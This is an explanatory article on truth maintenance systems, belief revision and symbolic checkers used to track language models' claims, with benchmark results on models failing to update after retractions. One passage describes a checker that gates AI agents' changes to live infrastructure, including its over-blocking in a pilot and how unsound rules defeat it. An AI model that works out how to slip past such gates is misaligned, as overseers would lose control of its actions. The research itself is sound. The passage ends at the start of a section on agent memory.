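# Symbolic consistency maintenance as a check on the claims language models make

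## What it means to keep a model's claims consistent

Symbolic consistency maintenance means recording, outside a language model, what the model has claimed and on what grounds, then using a conventional logical program to work out which claims can be true together. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing to produce text piece by piece. It normally has no record of its claims other than the text itself. It can contradict a claim it made a page earlier, or keep repeating a conclusion after a user has withdrawn the fact that supported it.

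*Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) describes this second failure in dialogue, where a model receives the right evidence and acknowledges it, but still gives an answer shaped by the interpretation it should have discarded. The problem seems to get worse in long conversations. Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations and found that models performed 39% worse on average over several turns than in a single turn, as reported in *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The models often failed to revise a wrong assumption even when later turns contradicted it.

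Programs that track the status of claims are much older than language models. In a 1978 master's thesis at MIT, Jon Doyle described the truth maintenance system, a separate module that maintained the beliefs of a larger problem-solving program. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, reviewed twelve years of work on such systems and judged that the seminal idea was the independent module, more than any particular algorithm. A second family of methods, abstract argumentation, goes back to a 1995 paper by Phan Minh Dung. It starts from arguments and the attacks between them, where an attack records that one argument counts against another. Researchers now connect both kinds of program, and related logic solvers, to language models.

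### A travel assistant and a museum

Suppose a travel assistant, built on a language model, is helping someone plan a short trip. The conversation contains these items.

| Letter | Content | How it enters |
|---|---|---|
| M | The museum opens on Mondays | The assistant asserts it |
| A | The user is in town on Monday | The assistant asserts it |
| T | The museum opens on Tuesdays | The assistant asserts it |
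| B | The user is in town on Tuesday | The assistant asserts it |
| W | A Monday visit is possible | The assistant concludes it from M and A |
| V | A visit is possible on this trip | The assistant concludes it from M and A, or separately from T and B |
| N | "Closed on Monday" | A notice turns up later |
| R | The notice is a year old | Someone remarks on it after that |

The problem is to decide which of the assistant's claims should stand once N has arrived, and which should stand once R has arrived as well. With eight items, a person can work this out by reading through them, but the methods are meant for records too long to check that way.

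### Claims and the links between them

A claim is a single statement that a model asserts and that can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as claiming that something is the case, so questions and greetings are not claims. One sentence can contain several claims. For example, "The museum opens on Mondays and Tuesdays" claims that the museum opens on Mondays (M) and that it opens on Tuesdays (T). It matters that a program stores these separately. In *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, Doyle (1992) points out that his own system can withdraw only what it represents explicitly as a separate item.

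A premise is a claim taken as given, from which others are derived, while an assumption is a claim adopted provisionally, which can later be dropped. The distinction matters in Doyle's system, which responds to a contradiction by looking for an assumption to drop and leaves the premises alone. Usage varies, and Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, applies "assumption" more broadly, to anything that a user or an outside system supplies.

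A justification is a record that one claim is held because certain others are. In the museum case, W has one justification, from M and A, and V has two. Doyle requires every derived belief (his word for a claim) to trace back to basic ones by at least one noncircular argument, so two claims that support only each other do not count as supported.

Justification differs from entailment, the relation in which a claim must be true if certain others are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives an example: if a university charges high fees, only the rich will enrol; it charges high fees; therefore only the rich will enrol. Anyone who accepts the two premises must accept the conclusion, whether or not the premises are true. Entailment depends on what the sentences mean, whereas a justification is an entry that some person or program has put in a file. Doyle's system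 imposes no logic on its entries, so it would store an absurd justification as readily as a sound one. Even the step from M and A to W is not an entailment without a further premise, roughly that being in town on an opening day is enough to make a visit possible.

A set of claims is consistent if they could all be true together, and contradictory if they could not. A contradiction can depend on more than two claims. The fees example becomes contradictory if we add the claim that a poor student has enrolled. Any two of the three claims (the conditional, the high fees and the poor student) can be true together, but all three cannot, so a program that compared claims only in pairs would miss the contradiction. Logic also doesn't determine which of the three claims to reject.

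A classical truth maintenance system does not interpret its entries, so the surrounding program has to mark which of them conflict. Doyle complains that many discussions wrongly credit the system with maintaining the consistency of beliefs. A solver, by contrast, is a program that can itself determine whether logical formulas can all be true together. It works only on formulas, so somebody first has to translate each sentence into one, a step called formalization.

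A consistent set of claims can still be false. For example, the opening hours in an old guidebook may be consistent with each other and all be out of date. Shapiro notes that none of the older systems can guarantee that any assertion it contains is true.

### Withdrawing a claim and denying it

Retraction means withdrawing a claim without asserting its opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) illustrates it with someone who believes, from reading a book, that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A knowledgeable friend then explains that the book is a historical novel. The reader stops believing that Cleopatra had a child, but has no reason to believe that she was childless.

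The standard theory of belief change distinguishes three operations. Contraction removes a claim and enough others that it no longer follows from the rest. Expansion adds a claim and removes nothing. Revision adds a claim and removes enough existing claims to avoid a contradiction. Revision by *p* is commonly defined as contraction by not-*p* followed by expansion by *p*. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) applies this distinction to language models, noting that withdrawing Q removes its assertion without adding not-Q, whereas adding not-Q while keeping Q produces a contradiction.

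A program therefore needs a way to represent a claim that it neither holds nor denies. Not holding a claim is easily confused with denying it, as McAllester's general interface for truth maintenance systems shows. When asked whether a claim follows from a set of premises, the system returns yes, no or unknown. "No" means that the claim does not follow from those premises, not that it is false.

Philosophers of language have reached a similar view by studying conversation. Caponetto, in *Actually, Scratch That!*, treats retraction as an act that ends the effects of an earlier act from that moment on. A speaker who retracts an assertion no longer has to justify it, but the original remark stays on the conversational record. Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues (2024), in *Nevermind*, model the effect of retraction as returning the common ground, roughly what the participants take as shared,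 to an earlier state computed from that record. Both accounts require the record to be kept. A program that erased a withdrawn claim could not explain why later conclusions changed.

Retracting a claim also raises the question of what to do with the conclusions drawn from it. Doyle's rule is to keep a belief until it loses its last independent justification.

### Why new information can remove a conclusion

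Ordinary deductive logic is monotonic, meaning that if a set of premises Σ entails φ, then Σ together with any further premises Σ′ also entails φ. Adding premises therefore never removes a conclusion, although taking premises away can.

In everyday reasoning, by contrast, a new fact can overturn a conclusion even when no earlier claim is withdrawn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) repeats the usual example, a bird called Tweety. Birds usually fly and Tweety is a bird, so we conclude that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, we drop that conclusion, though we still believe that Tweety is a bird and that birds usually fly. Logics that allow this are called non-monotonic, and Shapiro gives the form of rule that many of them use: if certain claims are in the store and certain others are *not* in it, then add the conclusion. "Tweety flies"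 would depend on the presence of "Tweety is a bird" and the absence of "Tweety is a penguin", so a record of why the program holds the conclusion has to include both.

Classical logic also handles conflicting information badly because it allows any claim to be derived from a contradiction. If a program keeps adding a model's assertions to a single set of premises, every claim follows from that set after the first contradiction. The program then cannot distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones until something resolves or isolates the conflict.

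### The shared design

Most systems that apply these ideas to language models divide the work the same way. A language model reads text and turns it into claims and links. A symbolic program stores them and checks them by fixed rules. The result then goes to a user or back to the model.

*Grounded Continuation* is a clear example. A language model that He and colleagues call the Interpreter sorts each remark in a conversation into one or more of eight operations. For instance, "Could be a retry loop" proposes a hypothesis, and "Wrong error code, 401, not 503" undermines one. The symbolic engine applies these operations to a dependency record, a stored network of claims and their justifications. The engine checks a new statement without calling a language model. It finds the matching entry and traces everything that entry depends on, and the statement passes only if all of these entries are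 still accepted. A third component describes the changes to the record in plain language and adds the description to the model's context. Users see this component's output when a statement fails.

*ABDA-NL* (2026), a tool for exploring arguments about a scenario, divides the work in nearly the same way. Its language model translates a plain-English fact or rule into a candidate formal statement, and a symbolic engine computes the outcome. Templates generate the explanations, so a user can explore a scenario without running a language model. The model also answers questions about the scenario's documents, and the server checks each citation and quotation before the user sees the answer. If a draft fails the check, the server returns it to the model once and identifies the problem. If the second draft also fails, the user sees a short notice instead.

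### What a verdict guarantees and what it takes on trust

This division of labour raises two questions about any such system. What does its verdict guarantee? And what does it take on trust?

A verdict usually guarantees less than its name suggests. *FOL-Proof* (2026) checks translations from English into first-order logic, a standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties. Its verdict "Certified" means that a formula is logically equivalent to at least one reading, or possible meaning, that the system has derived for the sentence, though the writer may have meant a different one. "NotDerivable" means that an exhaustive search of the constructions the system supports found no equivalent reading. Another verdict marks formulas that break the rules of the target language. The system can also abstain, or decline to give a verdict, so that an inconclusive check isn't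 counted as a success or a failure.

A similar caution applies to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025), which uses a solver to test whether the explanation given for an eligibility decision fits the legal rules. A negative result means that the explanation doesn't fit the rules, but the decision may still have been right.

Above all, these systems assume that the translation is correct. He and colleagues prove that a retraction in their record identifies exactly the entries that depend on the withdrawn one, but the proof covers only links already in the record. If the Interpreter missed a link, the engine cannot follow it. They therefore tested the two parts separately, once with updates that the benchmarks supplied in structured form and once with updates that GPT-4o extracted from raw text. Doing the translation twice offers less protection than it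 appears to. *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of logical reasoning problems, warns that two independently produced encodings can share a misreading even when their answers agree, and its procedure has a human logic expert check both against the source.

### Auditable verdicts

A verdict is auditable if an outsider can recompute it from a stored record and trace it back to the original text. A system can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

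*SCOPE* (2026), a theorem prover in which a language model chooses the steps, illustrates recomputation. The model outputs a chain of operations from a restricted vocabulary, and a deterministic engine can replay the chain and check each step. The paper's error analysis used this to locate the first error in 101 chains, always at the final step. Free-text proofs can't be checked mechanically in this way. If a system starts from ordinary prose, the stored record also has to include the claims or formulas the language model produced, because the model may translate the same sentence differently if it is run again.

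Tracing requires links from the formal record to the original wording. HyperLogic's audit links each substantive statement in a problem to the variables or constraints that represent it, and requires an explanation for any statement that imposes no logical condition. In the public-sector framework, the solver extracts a minimal set of constraints that cannot all hold and maps them back to specific legal provisions, which gives a person appealing a decision something specific to dispute.

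An auditable verdict can still be wrong. Suppose the travel assistant's model had stored N as a claim about a different museum. An outsider who reran the check would get the same mistaken result, but could trace the entry back to the notice and find the mistake by reading it.

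## Truth maintenance systems: recording why each claim is held

In a single page, Doyle's *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (1977) set out the classical design for recording claims and their grounds. A full paper followed in 1979. One program, the problem solver, draws conclusions and reports each with its grounds to the truth maintenance system, which records them and works out which conclusions currently have support. When the claims come from a language model, the model takes the problem solver's place, usually with a second program that extracts the claims from its text.

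### Nodes, justifications and labels

The system gives each claim a node and labels the node *in* if it currently has support, meaning at least one valid justification, and *out* if it doesn't. In *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, Doyle (1978) calls the most common kind a support-list justification. It consists of two lists of other nodes, an IN list and an OUT list, and is valid when every node on the IN list is *in* and every node on the OUT list is *out*.

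These two lists are enough to distinguish premises, derived claims and assumptions. A premise has a justification with both lists empty, which is always valid. An ordinary derived claim has entries only on its IN list. An assumption has at least one entry on its OUT list, so it holds as long as the system has no support for anything on that list.

The table below shows one way to store the museum conversation. M is an assumption with N on its OUT list, so the assistant holds that the museum opens on Mondays unless it finds support for "Closed on Monday". N has a node from the start but gets a justification only when the notice turns up. That justification has R on its OUT list, because a year-old notice is no longer a good reason to think the museum is closed on Mondays. A, T and B are premises, to keep the example short.

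| Node | Justification | At the start | M withdrawn | Or: N arrives | Then R arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | N is out | in | out | out | in |
| A, T, B | None needed | in | in | in | in |
| W | M and A are in | in | out | out | in |
| V | M and A are in, or T and B are in | in | in | in | in |
| N | R is out (added with the notice) | out | out | in | out |
| R | None needed (added with the remark) | out | out | out | in |

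Suppose first the assistant withdraws M. The system labels M out and follows the links forward from it. W has no other justification, so it goes out too. V loses the justification from M and A but stays in, because T and B also support it and are still in. N stays out because nobody has yet given a reason to think the museum is closed.

If the notice arrives instead, N comes in and invalidates M's justification, with the same result for W and V. If someone then says that the notice is a year old, R comes in, N goes out and M regains its support. W also comes back in, and the problem solver doesn't have to derive it again because the justification from M and A is still on record. Researchers in abstract argumentation study this pattern, in which one objection defeats another, more generally.

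In Doyle's system, a claim and its denial have separate nodes. Because the system doesn't interpret its entries, both nodes can be in, both can be out, or one can be in and the other out (Mason, 1992, *A Beginner's Guide to Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*).

### Circular support

Relabelling is harder than in the museum case when justifications form loops. Doyle's example uses the equations x + y = 4, x = 1 and y = 3. The problem solver derives y = 3 from the first two and records the step. Later x = 1 loses its original support, but by then y = 3 has separate support, so the problem solver derives x = 1 from it and records that step too. Then y = 3 loses its separate support. A program that only checked whether each node had a valid justification would keep both x = 1 and y = 3, even though neither has any support independent of the other.

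Doyle's requirement of well-founded support, which bans circular arguments, rules this out. After a retraction, the system has to suspend every node whose current support depended on the withdrawn claim, then restore only those it can support from outside the suspended group. A conclusion can't keep its label just because it has another justification. In the algebra example, neither equation has support from outside the group, so the system labels both "out".

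Loops that run through OUT lists, by contrast, can have more than one acceptable labelling. If "the visit is on Monday" stands unless "the visit is on Tuesday" is in, and vice versa, then either claim can be in as long as the other is out, and the system has to pick one.

Some loops have no acceptable labelling, and Doyle's relabelling procedure never terminates on them. In Mason's three-node example, X is in if Y is out, Y is in if Z is out, and Z is in if X is out. If X is in, then Y must be out, so Z is in, so X is out. If X is out, then Z is in, so Y is out, so X is in. Doyle treated these loops as bugs in the surrounding program, and found that they usually came from confusing *out* with *false*. For example, someone who wants to assume F might write that F is in if F is out, when they mean that F is in if the *denial* of F is out. That seems an easy mistake for a language model to make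 too, if it writes the justifications.

### Tracing a contradiction to its assumptions

In the table, whoever stored M already knew that N would count against it, but often nobody has foreseen the conflict. Suppose M and N are unrelated assumptions, each held as long as its own denial is out. When the problem solver detects that they can't both be true, it adds a node justified by M and N and marks it as a contradiction.

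The system then starts dependency-directed backtracking, which traces the contradiction's support backwards and collects the assumptions in it, here M and N. It skips A, T and B because the contradiction doesn't depend on them. Next it creates a nogood, a node recording that M and N can't both hold, and gives it a justification that will survive the removal of the contradiction. Finally it picks one of the assumptions to drop. If it picks M, it gives the denial of M a new justification, based on the nogood and N. The denial comes in, M goes out, and W goes out with it. If the contradiction still has support, perhaps through another chain of justifications, the process repeats until the contradiction is out or no assumptions remain in its support.

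The older method, chronological backtracking, undid the most recent choice first. Shapiro imagines a store of 100 assertions in which the 101st reveals a contradiction. The program would withdraw number 100, then number 99, and so on, even if number 3 was the faulty one. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) illustrates the wasted work with a small puzzle that has three two-way choices, where each option requires a slow calculation. Trying every combination takes 24 calculations and chronological backtracking takes 14, of which eight are avoidable.

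Doyle's procedure searches only assumptions and treats ordinary derivations as correct. If someone had stored M as a premise, the system could have dropped only N.

Even among assumptions, the choice of culprit is arbitrary. Nothing in the record makes the notice more or less credible than the assistant. Some later systems leave the choice to a person. Shapiro describes one, SNeBR, that shows the user every possible culprit and lets them choose. For someone checking a language model, the nogood is therefore more useful than the repair, because it identifies a set of claims that can't all be true given the recorded justifications, while the repair may drop the wrong claim.

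### De Kleer's system: labels that list assumptions

Doyle's system represents one state of belief at a time. A program has to relabel the record twice to see what would follow if the notice were right and if it were wrong. This frustrated Johan de Kleer, who worked on programs that find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program first assumes that every component works, then predicts the voltages and compares them with measurements. When a prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong. The program needs to keep track of several incompatible possibilities while it decides what to measure next.

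De Kleer's solution was to replace *in* and *out* with a label that lists environments in which a claim holds. An environment is a set of assumptions, and a claim holds in it if the claim follows from those assumptions by the recorded justifications. A nogood is an environment from which a contradiction follows.

To run the museum example this way, we enter M, A, T, B and N as assumptions. Premises hold everywhere and never appear in a label, so a program can't use labels to find what depends on them. The label of M is just {M}, and similarly for the others. To compute W's label, the system merges an environment from M's label with one from A's, which gives {M, A}. V gets {M, A} from one justification and {T, B} from the other, so its label contains both, and V holds in any consistent environment that includes M and A, or T and B.

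De Kleer requires four properties of every label. The table shows what each requires and gives a label for V that would violate it.

| Property | Requirement | A faulty label for V |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The claim follows from every environment listed | {M, A}, {T} |
| Consistent | No environment listed is contradictory | {M, A}, {T, B}, if M alone is a nogood |
| Complete | Every consistent environment that yields the claim includes a listed one | {M, A} |
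| Minimal | No environment listed includes another | {M, A}, {T, B}, {A, T, B} |

When labels are longer, the system merges every combination and then discards what it doesn't need. In one of de Kleer's examples, with the five assumptions numbered here from 1 to 5, x + y = 1 has the label {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and x = 1 has the label {1, 3}, {4, 5}. The set {1, 2, 5} is a nogood. From the two equations the problem solver derives y = 0. Merging each environment in one label with each in the other gives four candidates:

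- {1, 2, 3}, which stays.
- {1, 2, 4, 5}, which goes because it includes the nogood.
- {1, 2, 3, 4}, which goes because it includes {1, 2, 3} and so adds nothing.
- {2, 3, 4, 5}, which stays.

If a node's label changes, the system recomputes the labels of everything derived from that node, and repeats this until no labels change. The process must end because there are finitely many assumptions. The system handles circular justifications correctly. If two claims support only each other, both labels stay empty. Passing an environment around a loop never removes assumptions from it, so the system discards the result. The basic system also has no OUT lists, which rules out loops like Mason's.

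### What the notice does to the labels

Suppose the problem solver reports that M and N conflict, so that {M, N} becomes a nogood. The labels of W and V stay the same, since neither {M, A} nor {T, B} contains both M and N, but fewer environments are now consistent. Five assumptions can form 32 environments, counting the empty one. Eight of these contain both M and N, so 24 remain. In {M, A, T, B}, a Monday visit and a visit on the trip are both possible. In {N, A, T, B}, only the claim about the trip holds. The system can keep both possibilities without having to accept or reject the notice.

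Now suppose someone confirms the notice, and N becomes a premise. A premise needs no assumptions, so its label is the empty environment. The system recomputes the contradiction by merging {M} with the empty set, which gives {M}, so M is now a nogood by itself. The system deletes every environment that contains M, which leaves W with an empty label and V with {T, B}. W's node and justification stay in the record, but W no longer follows from any consistent set of assumptions.

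The remark that the notice is a year old would then require withdrawing a premise, which means deleting its justification. De Kleer advises against doing this directly. The system would have to cancel the nogood {M}, restore any larger nogoods it had replaced and possibly revise every label in the record. He suggests instead attaching an extra assumption to any justification that might later fail. Here that assumption could be "the notice is current". N would depend on this assumption, which would conflict with M. The remark would then contradict the assumption without affecting M.

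A record of a language model's claims should store very little as a premise. A claim that seems certain when it is recorded may need to be retracted later, and a truth maintenance system can retract an assumption with much less work than a premise.

### The cost of labels

Each assumption is either in an environment or not, so *n* assumptions can form 2ⁿ environments. Ten assumptions give 1,024, and 64 give about 18 billion billion. De Kleer still considered the system practical with 1,000 assumptions. It never lists all the environments, because a minimal label records only the smallest ones. A small nogood can also rule out a huge number of larger sets.

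Labels can still grow very quickly. On a ten-day trip, each day's plan might rest on either of two assumptions, say a train or a bus. The claim that the whole trip is possible then holds in every combination of one assumption per day. Its label must list all 2¹⁰, or 1,024, of these environments, because none includes another. Just 20 assumptions and 21 justifications produce this label, and each further day doubles its length.

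Mason's group ran into this overhead in a program for interpreting signals. Their first truth maintenance system closely followed de Kleer's design and, in Mason's words, "ran like a snail". Most of the computing time went to dependency information, so the group had to simplify the records. Mason concluded that a system designed to find every solution is inefficient for tasks that need only one or a few.

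A recent design sets hard limits to control the amount of computation. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that decides whether AI agents may change live computing infrastructure. In its main example, a database's primary copy stops responding. Promoting a backup is the right response if the primary has crashed, but if it is healthy and cut off by a network fault, promotion would leave two copies accepting changes. Language models propose a diagnosis as a chain of rules that starts from digitally signed sensor readings, and a conventional program checks the chain and keeps de Kleer-style labels.

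The program accepts at most 64 readings at a time, so it can store an environment as a 64-bit number and compare two environments in a single step. A proof may use at most six readings, and a label may hold at most 64 environments. Sixty-four readings can form about 83 million sets of six or fewer, so a label could reach its limit. When a label is full, a new environment can only replace a larger one that includes it. If there is no such environment, the program leaves the label unchanged and records that it has exceeded its budget.

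Of the four properties, this gives up completeness and keeps soundness. The program may fail to register a valid proof, but it won't register an invalid one. He and Yu arranged the rest of the system so that a missing proof leads to caution. The program refuses an action if it can't find enough support for it, and keeps treating a fault as possible unless it finds enough evidence against it.

Strict checking can also be too cautious. In an early pilot with five models and 40 cases, it blocked every unsafe action, but it also blocked action in all 19 incidents where the agents should have acted, and discarded 140 of 284 proofs. The final system tries to recover some of these cases by requesting more readings before giving up. The models also help search for proofs. In tests with at least 80 background rules and proofs two to four steps deep, a program that tried to derive every possible conclusion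 reached its limits and approved none of eight cases. When an untrusted proposer supplied the relevant proofs, the same checker verified them in less than a third of a millisecond.

The limits don't remove the need to trust the rules. He and Yu's proofs assume that every rule leads from truths to truths, and that a set of true readings never triggers a recorded conflict. He and Yu list unsound rules among the ways the system can still fail. Suppose an engineer wrote a rule that a database has crashed whenever it stops answering. The checker would apply the rule correctly and could approve a promotion while the original copy was still running. Signatures don't help, because they only show which sensor sent a reading, and a misconfigured sensor can sign a false one.

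### A theory of belief change without justifications

AGM, the standard theory of belief change and the source of the contraction, expansion and revision operations described earlier, stores no justifications. It is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985, and it represents a state of belief as a set of sentences that contains all its own logical consequences. Gärdenfors (2011), in *The dynamics of belief systems*, contrasts two views of belief change. On a foundations theory, of which Doyle's system is the usual example, a belief should be given up when it loses its justification. AGM is the usual example of a coherence theory, on which all that matters is how well a belief fits with the rest, not where it came from.

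The two can disagree about the museum. Suppose we contract by M, so that the system no longer holds that the museum opens on Mondays. AGM asks us to lose as little as possible. It requires W to go only if W, together with the other beliefs that remain, would bring M back. If the belief set says only that being in town on an opening day is *enough* for a visit, W doesn't imply M, and W can stay. The assistant could go on saying that a Monday visit is possible with no reason left for saying so. Doyle's system removes W because the record shows where it came from. (If the belief set also says that a visit *requires* the museum to be open, AGM can't keep W alongside A and that requirement after contracting by M.)

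A more general difference concerns recovery, the principle that if you withdraw a claim and then add it back, you regain everything you lost. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recovery holds in AGM but not in closely related models that work from a smaller base of beliefs. The reader in the earlier example gave up the belief that Cleopatra had a child after learning that the book was a novel. If a reliable source now says that she did have a child, recovery also restores the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter, though both came only from the novel. In a truth maintenance system, the new source supports "Cleopatra had a child", but the claims about a son and a daughter still depend on the book, so they stay out.

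AGM offers guidance on which belief to drop, while truth maintenance offers little. As Shapiro reports it, AGM recommends keeping the loss of information small and giving up the least important, or least entrenched, beliefs first. Shapiro knew of no truth maintenance system that used the first rule to choose which belief to drop. One system, SNePSwD, could follow the second if the user had ranked the assertions.

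The theory is much harder to turn into a program, though. Almeida and Casals note in *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) that AGM revision is generally co-NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. They add that the theory gives little guidance on data structures or on how to obtain the ranking it needs. They look to the older systems for practical ideas. The two research traditions could have helped each other earlier, but Shapiro found in 1998 that almost no publication in one cited the other.

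### Harman's objection

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that the foundations view makes unreasonable demands on people, because they don't keep track of their justifications. They remember that a restaurant is good, or that a country has two official languages, long after forgetting how they found out. If they had to drop every belief whose justification they had forgotten, they would lose most of what they know. Harman thought it more sensible to keep a belief until there is a positive reason to doubt it.

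This objection to truth maintenance is easy to answer, because a machine can keep the records that people don't. Storing a justification takes little memory, and some memory systems for AI agents now do it. The hard part is working out what a large set of justifications implies, as the ten-day trip shows.

Harman's point does apply to language models, however, since they normally keep no record beyond their text. If a user asks for the grounds of an answer, the model writes new text, which may not match whatever produced the answer. So a separate program has to record the justifications as the model makes its claims, and that program can record only the reasons it finds in the text or can infer. These may not be the model's actual reasons.

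### What the guarantee covers

Doyle later preferred to call the invention "reason maintenance", describing this name as less deceptive (Doyle, 1983). The system guarantees only that its labels are correct for the justifications in its record. If W depends only on M in the record, W will go out whenever M does, and anyone with a copy of the record can confirm this. The premises may still be false, the steps unsound or the record incomplete.

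An incomplete record can keep a claim in after it has lost its support, or put a claim out while it still has support. Suppose the assistant wrote "You could go on Monday, since you'll be in town", and the extracting program recorded W as depending only on A. If the assistant then withdrew M, W would stay in, although the user no longer had any reason to expect the museum to be open. Or suppose the program recorded V's justification from M and A but missed the one from T and B. Withdrawing M would then put V out, and the assistant might cancel the visit even though the museum was open on Tuesday.

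## Withdrawing a supporting fact from models and from agent memory

When the travel assistant withdraws M, a truth maintenance system keeps V, because T and B still support it. Park and colleagues tested whether language models can do the same from the conversation alone. On their simplest task, the models were right less than half the time when a withdrawal should have left the answer unchanged.

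### Answers that should stay the same

Each case has two stages. In the simplest task, SimplePriority, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. Suppose A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority. The model answers, then a second message withdraws the statement that B has priority and repeats the question. B is still the right choice, now because of the score. In a paired case, A scores 9 and B scores 7, so the answer should change to A. At the second stage, the model's input still includes the whole conversation, with the withdrawn statement and the model's first answer.

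The other three tasks come from existing benchmarks. In bAbI, the model uses reports of people's movements to work out where someone is. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for ten models that anyone can download and run.

| Task | Before the withdrawal | Should stay, answer only | Should stay, brief reasoning | Should change, answer only | Should change, brief reasoning |
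|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

SimplePriority gives the clearest result because every model answered correctly before the withdrawal, whereas many first answers on the other tasks were already wrong. The 81.3% on FOLIO is less impressive because the correct new answer there is always "Unknown". A model that replied "Unknown" after every withdrawal would get all the "should change" cases right.

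The averages hide large differences between models. On SimplePriority, Qwen3-14B kept the right candidate in only 17.1% of the "should stay" cases but was right in all the "should change" cases, so it seems to have treated a withdrawal as a signal to switch. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 91.1% and 96.8%, respectively.

Writing a brief reason before the answer helped a good deal, but some of the reasoning was wrong. For example, after a message withdrew one candidate's priority, some responses left out that candidate and compared only the other two. This resembles the confusion between retracting a claim and denying it.

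Telling five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy in the "should stay" cases by only 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to answer carefully. When models were trained and tested on the same task, fine-tuning (further training on examples) raised average accuracy in these cases by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. Training on SimplePriority alone added only 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other tasks, so the models may have learned the patterns of a task more than a general way to reassess evidence.

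All ten models were small, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the results may not carry over to today's leading models.

### Why a justification network keeps the answer

A justification network gets the SimplePriority cases right by construction. We can give the node "choose B" two justifications. One has "B has priority" on its IN list. The other has "B has the highest score" on its IN list and "someone has priority" on its OUT list. At first only the priority justification is valid. Withdrawing B's priority invalidates it and puts "someone has priority" out. If B has the highest score, the score justification becomes valid and "choose B" stays in. If A has the highest score, "choose B" loses all its support and "choose A" comes in.

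When a fact is withdrawn, the program works out which justifications are still valid, and its earlier answer doesn't affect the result. It therefore doesn't have to judge whether the withdrawal calls for a new answer. As before, this depends on a complete record. If the record contained only the priority justification, the program would drop B, as many of the models did.

### Keeping track of several possibilities

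In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give models the harder problem of listing every hypothesis that still fits the evidence. In one task, the hypotheses are faults in an electrical circuit and the evidence is a series of meter readings, much like the problem that led de Kleer to his labels. In the other, the hypotheses are rules that might explain why some sets of three numbers get a "yes" and others a "no". A symbolic program computes the correct list after each message.

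The researchers measured three kinds of failure:

- **Failed stay:** new evidence leaves the correct list unchanged, but the model gives a different one.
- **Failed update:** a message corrects an earlier piece of evidence, and the model doesn't revise its list properly. A proper revision may have to restore a hypothesis that the faulty evidence had ruled out.
- **Failed isolation:** the model gives the right list in a clean conversation but the wrong one when the conversation also contains irrelevant remarks, such as appeals to authority.

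On the number task, Qwen3.5-9B had failure rates of 47.0%, 60.0% and 83.7% respectively. One bad attempt out of three counted as a failure. A prompt that spelled out the correct procedure raised the rate of failed updates to 69.0%. Updates also failed more often as the gap between the faulty evidence and its correction grew.

Reinforcement learning that rewarded lists for overlapping with the correct one cut failure rates by 70.9% on average across two models. The benefit did carry over to a different task. After training only on the number task, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of failed updates on circuits fell from 98.0% to 28.3%.

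Larger models have this problem too. In a pilot on 135 number problems containing irrelevant remarks, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus had error rates between 20.0% and 46.7%. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

### Withdrawing only the affected work

Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, have to revise plans as well as answers. *NAQD Env* (Abouzahra, 2026) gives an example with three planned actions. The first needs evidence *p*, the second can use either *p* or independent evidence *q*, and the third needs neither. If an update invalidates *p*, the agent should withdraw only the first action. It can resume that action if someone repairs *p* and nothing else blocks it.

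The benchmark gives the model all these dependencies. At each step, the model chooses one of eight options for each action; the options include proceed, verify, withdraw and resume. Abouzahra tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 350 scenarios, using three prompts, for 3,150 runs. The models withdrew at most 6% of the actions that a change had just blocked. Only one run matched the reference policy completely.

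In 34 cases where an action still had another source of support, none of the models wrongly withdrew it. This is weak evidence of good judgement, because a model that almost never withdraws anything would also pass this test.

These results look like the opposite of those from SimplePriority, where models gave up correct answers too readily, but the formats differ a lot. Here the models had to follow a long policy and fit each reply into 384 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), which Abouzahra notes may have caused some of the errors. The contrast still shows why a test needs both "should change" and "should stay" cases. A model that always switches would look excellent if tested only on the first kind, as would a model that never withdraws if tested only on the second.

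Training examples also have to include both actions that should be withdrawn and actions that an alternative still supports. On one set of scenarios, Qwen2.5-3B withdrew 5% of blocked actions before fine-tuning and 71% after. But a version trained on a simpler curriculum, with no surviving alternatives, wrongly withdrew 26 of the 34 actions that still had support. A version trained with such alternatives withdrew none of them. This comparison is suggestive at best because it uses only one trained model per curriculum.

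Abouzahra also ran the original models' replies through a simulated gate that checked each proposed action against the dependency information. The gate blocked every violation, although the models still proposed just as many. The gate relied on a correct record, which an agent in ordinary use might not have.

### Memories that store dependencies

Many agents keep notes between sessions in a memory outside the model. A note that is accurate when the agent writes it can become misleading if something it depends on changes. PACMI, Tether and TRACE are recent systems for withdrawing such notes. They differ mainly in where the links between notes come from.

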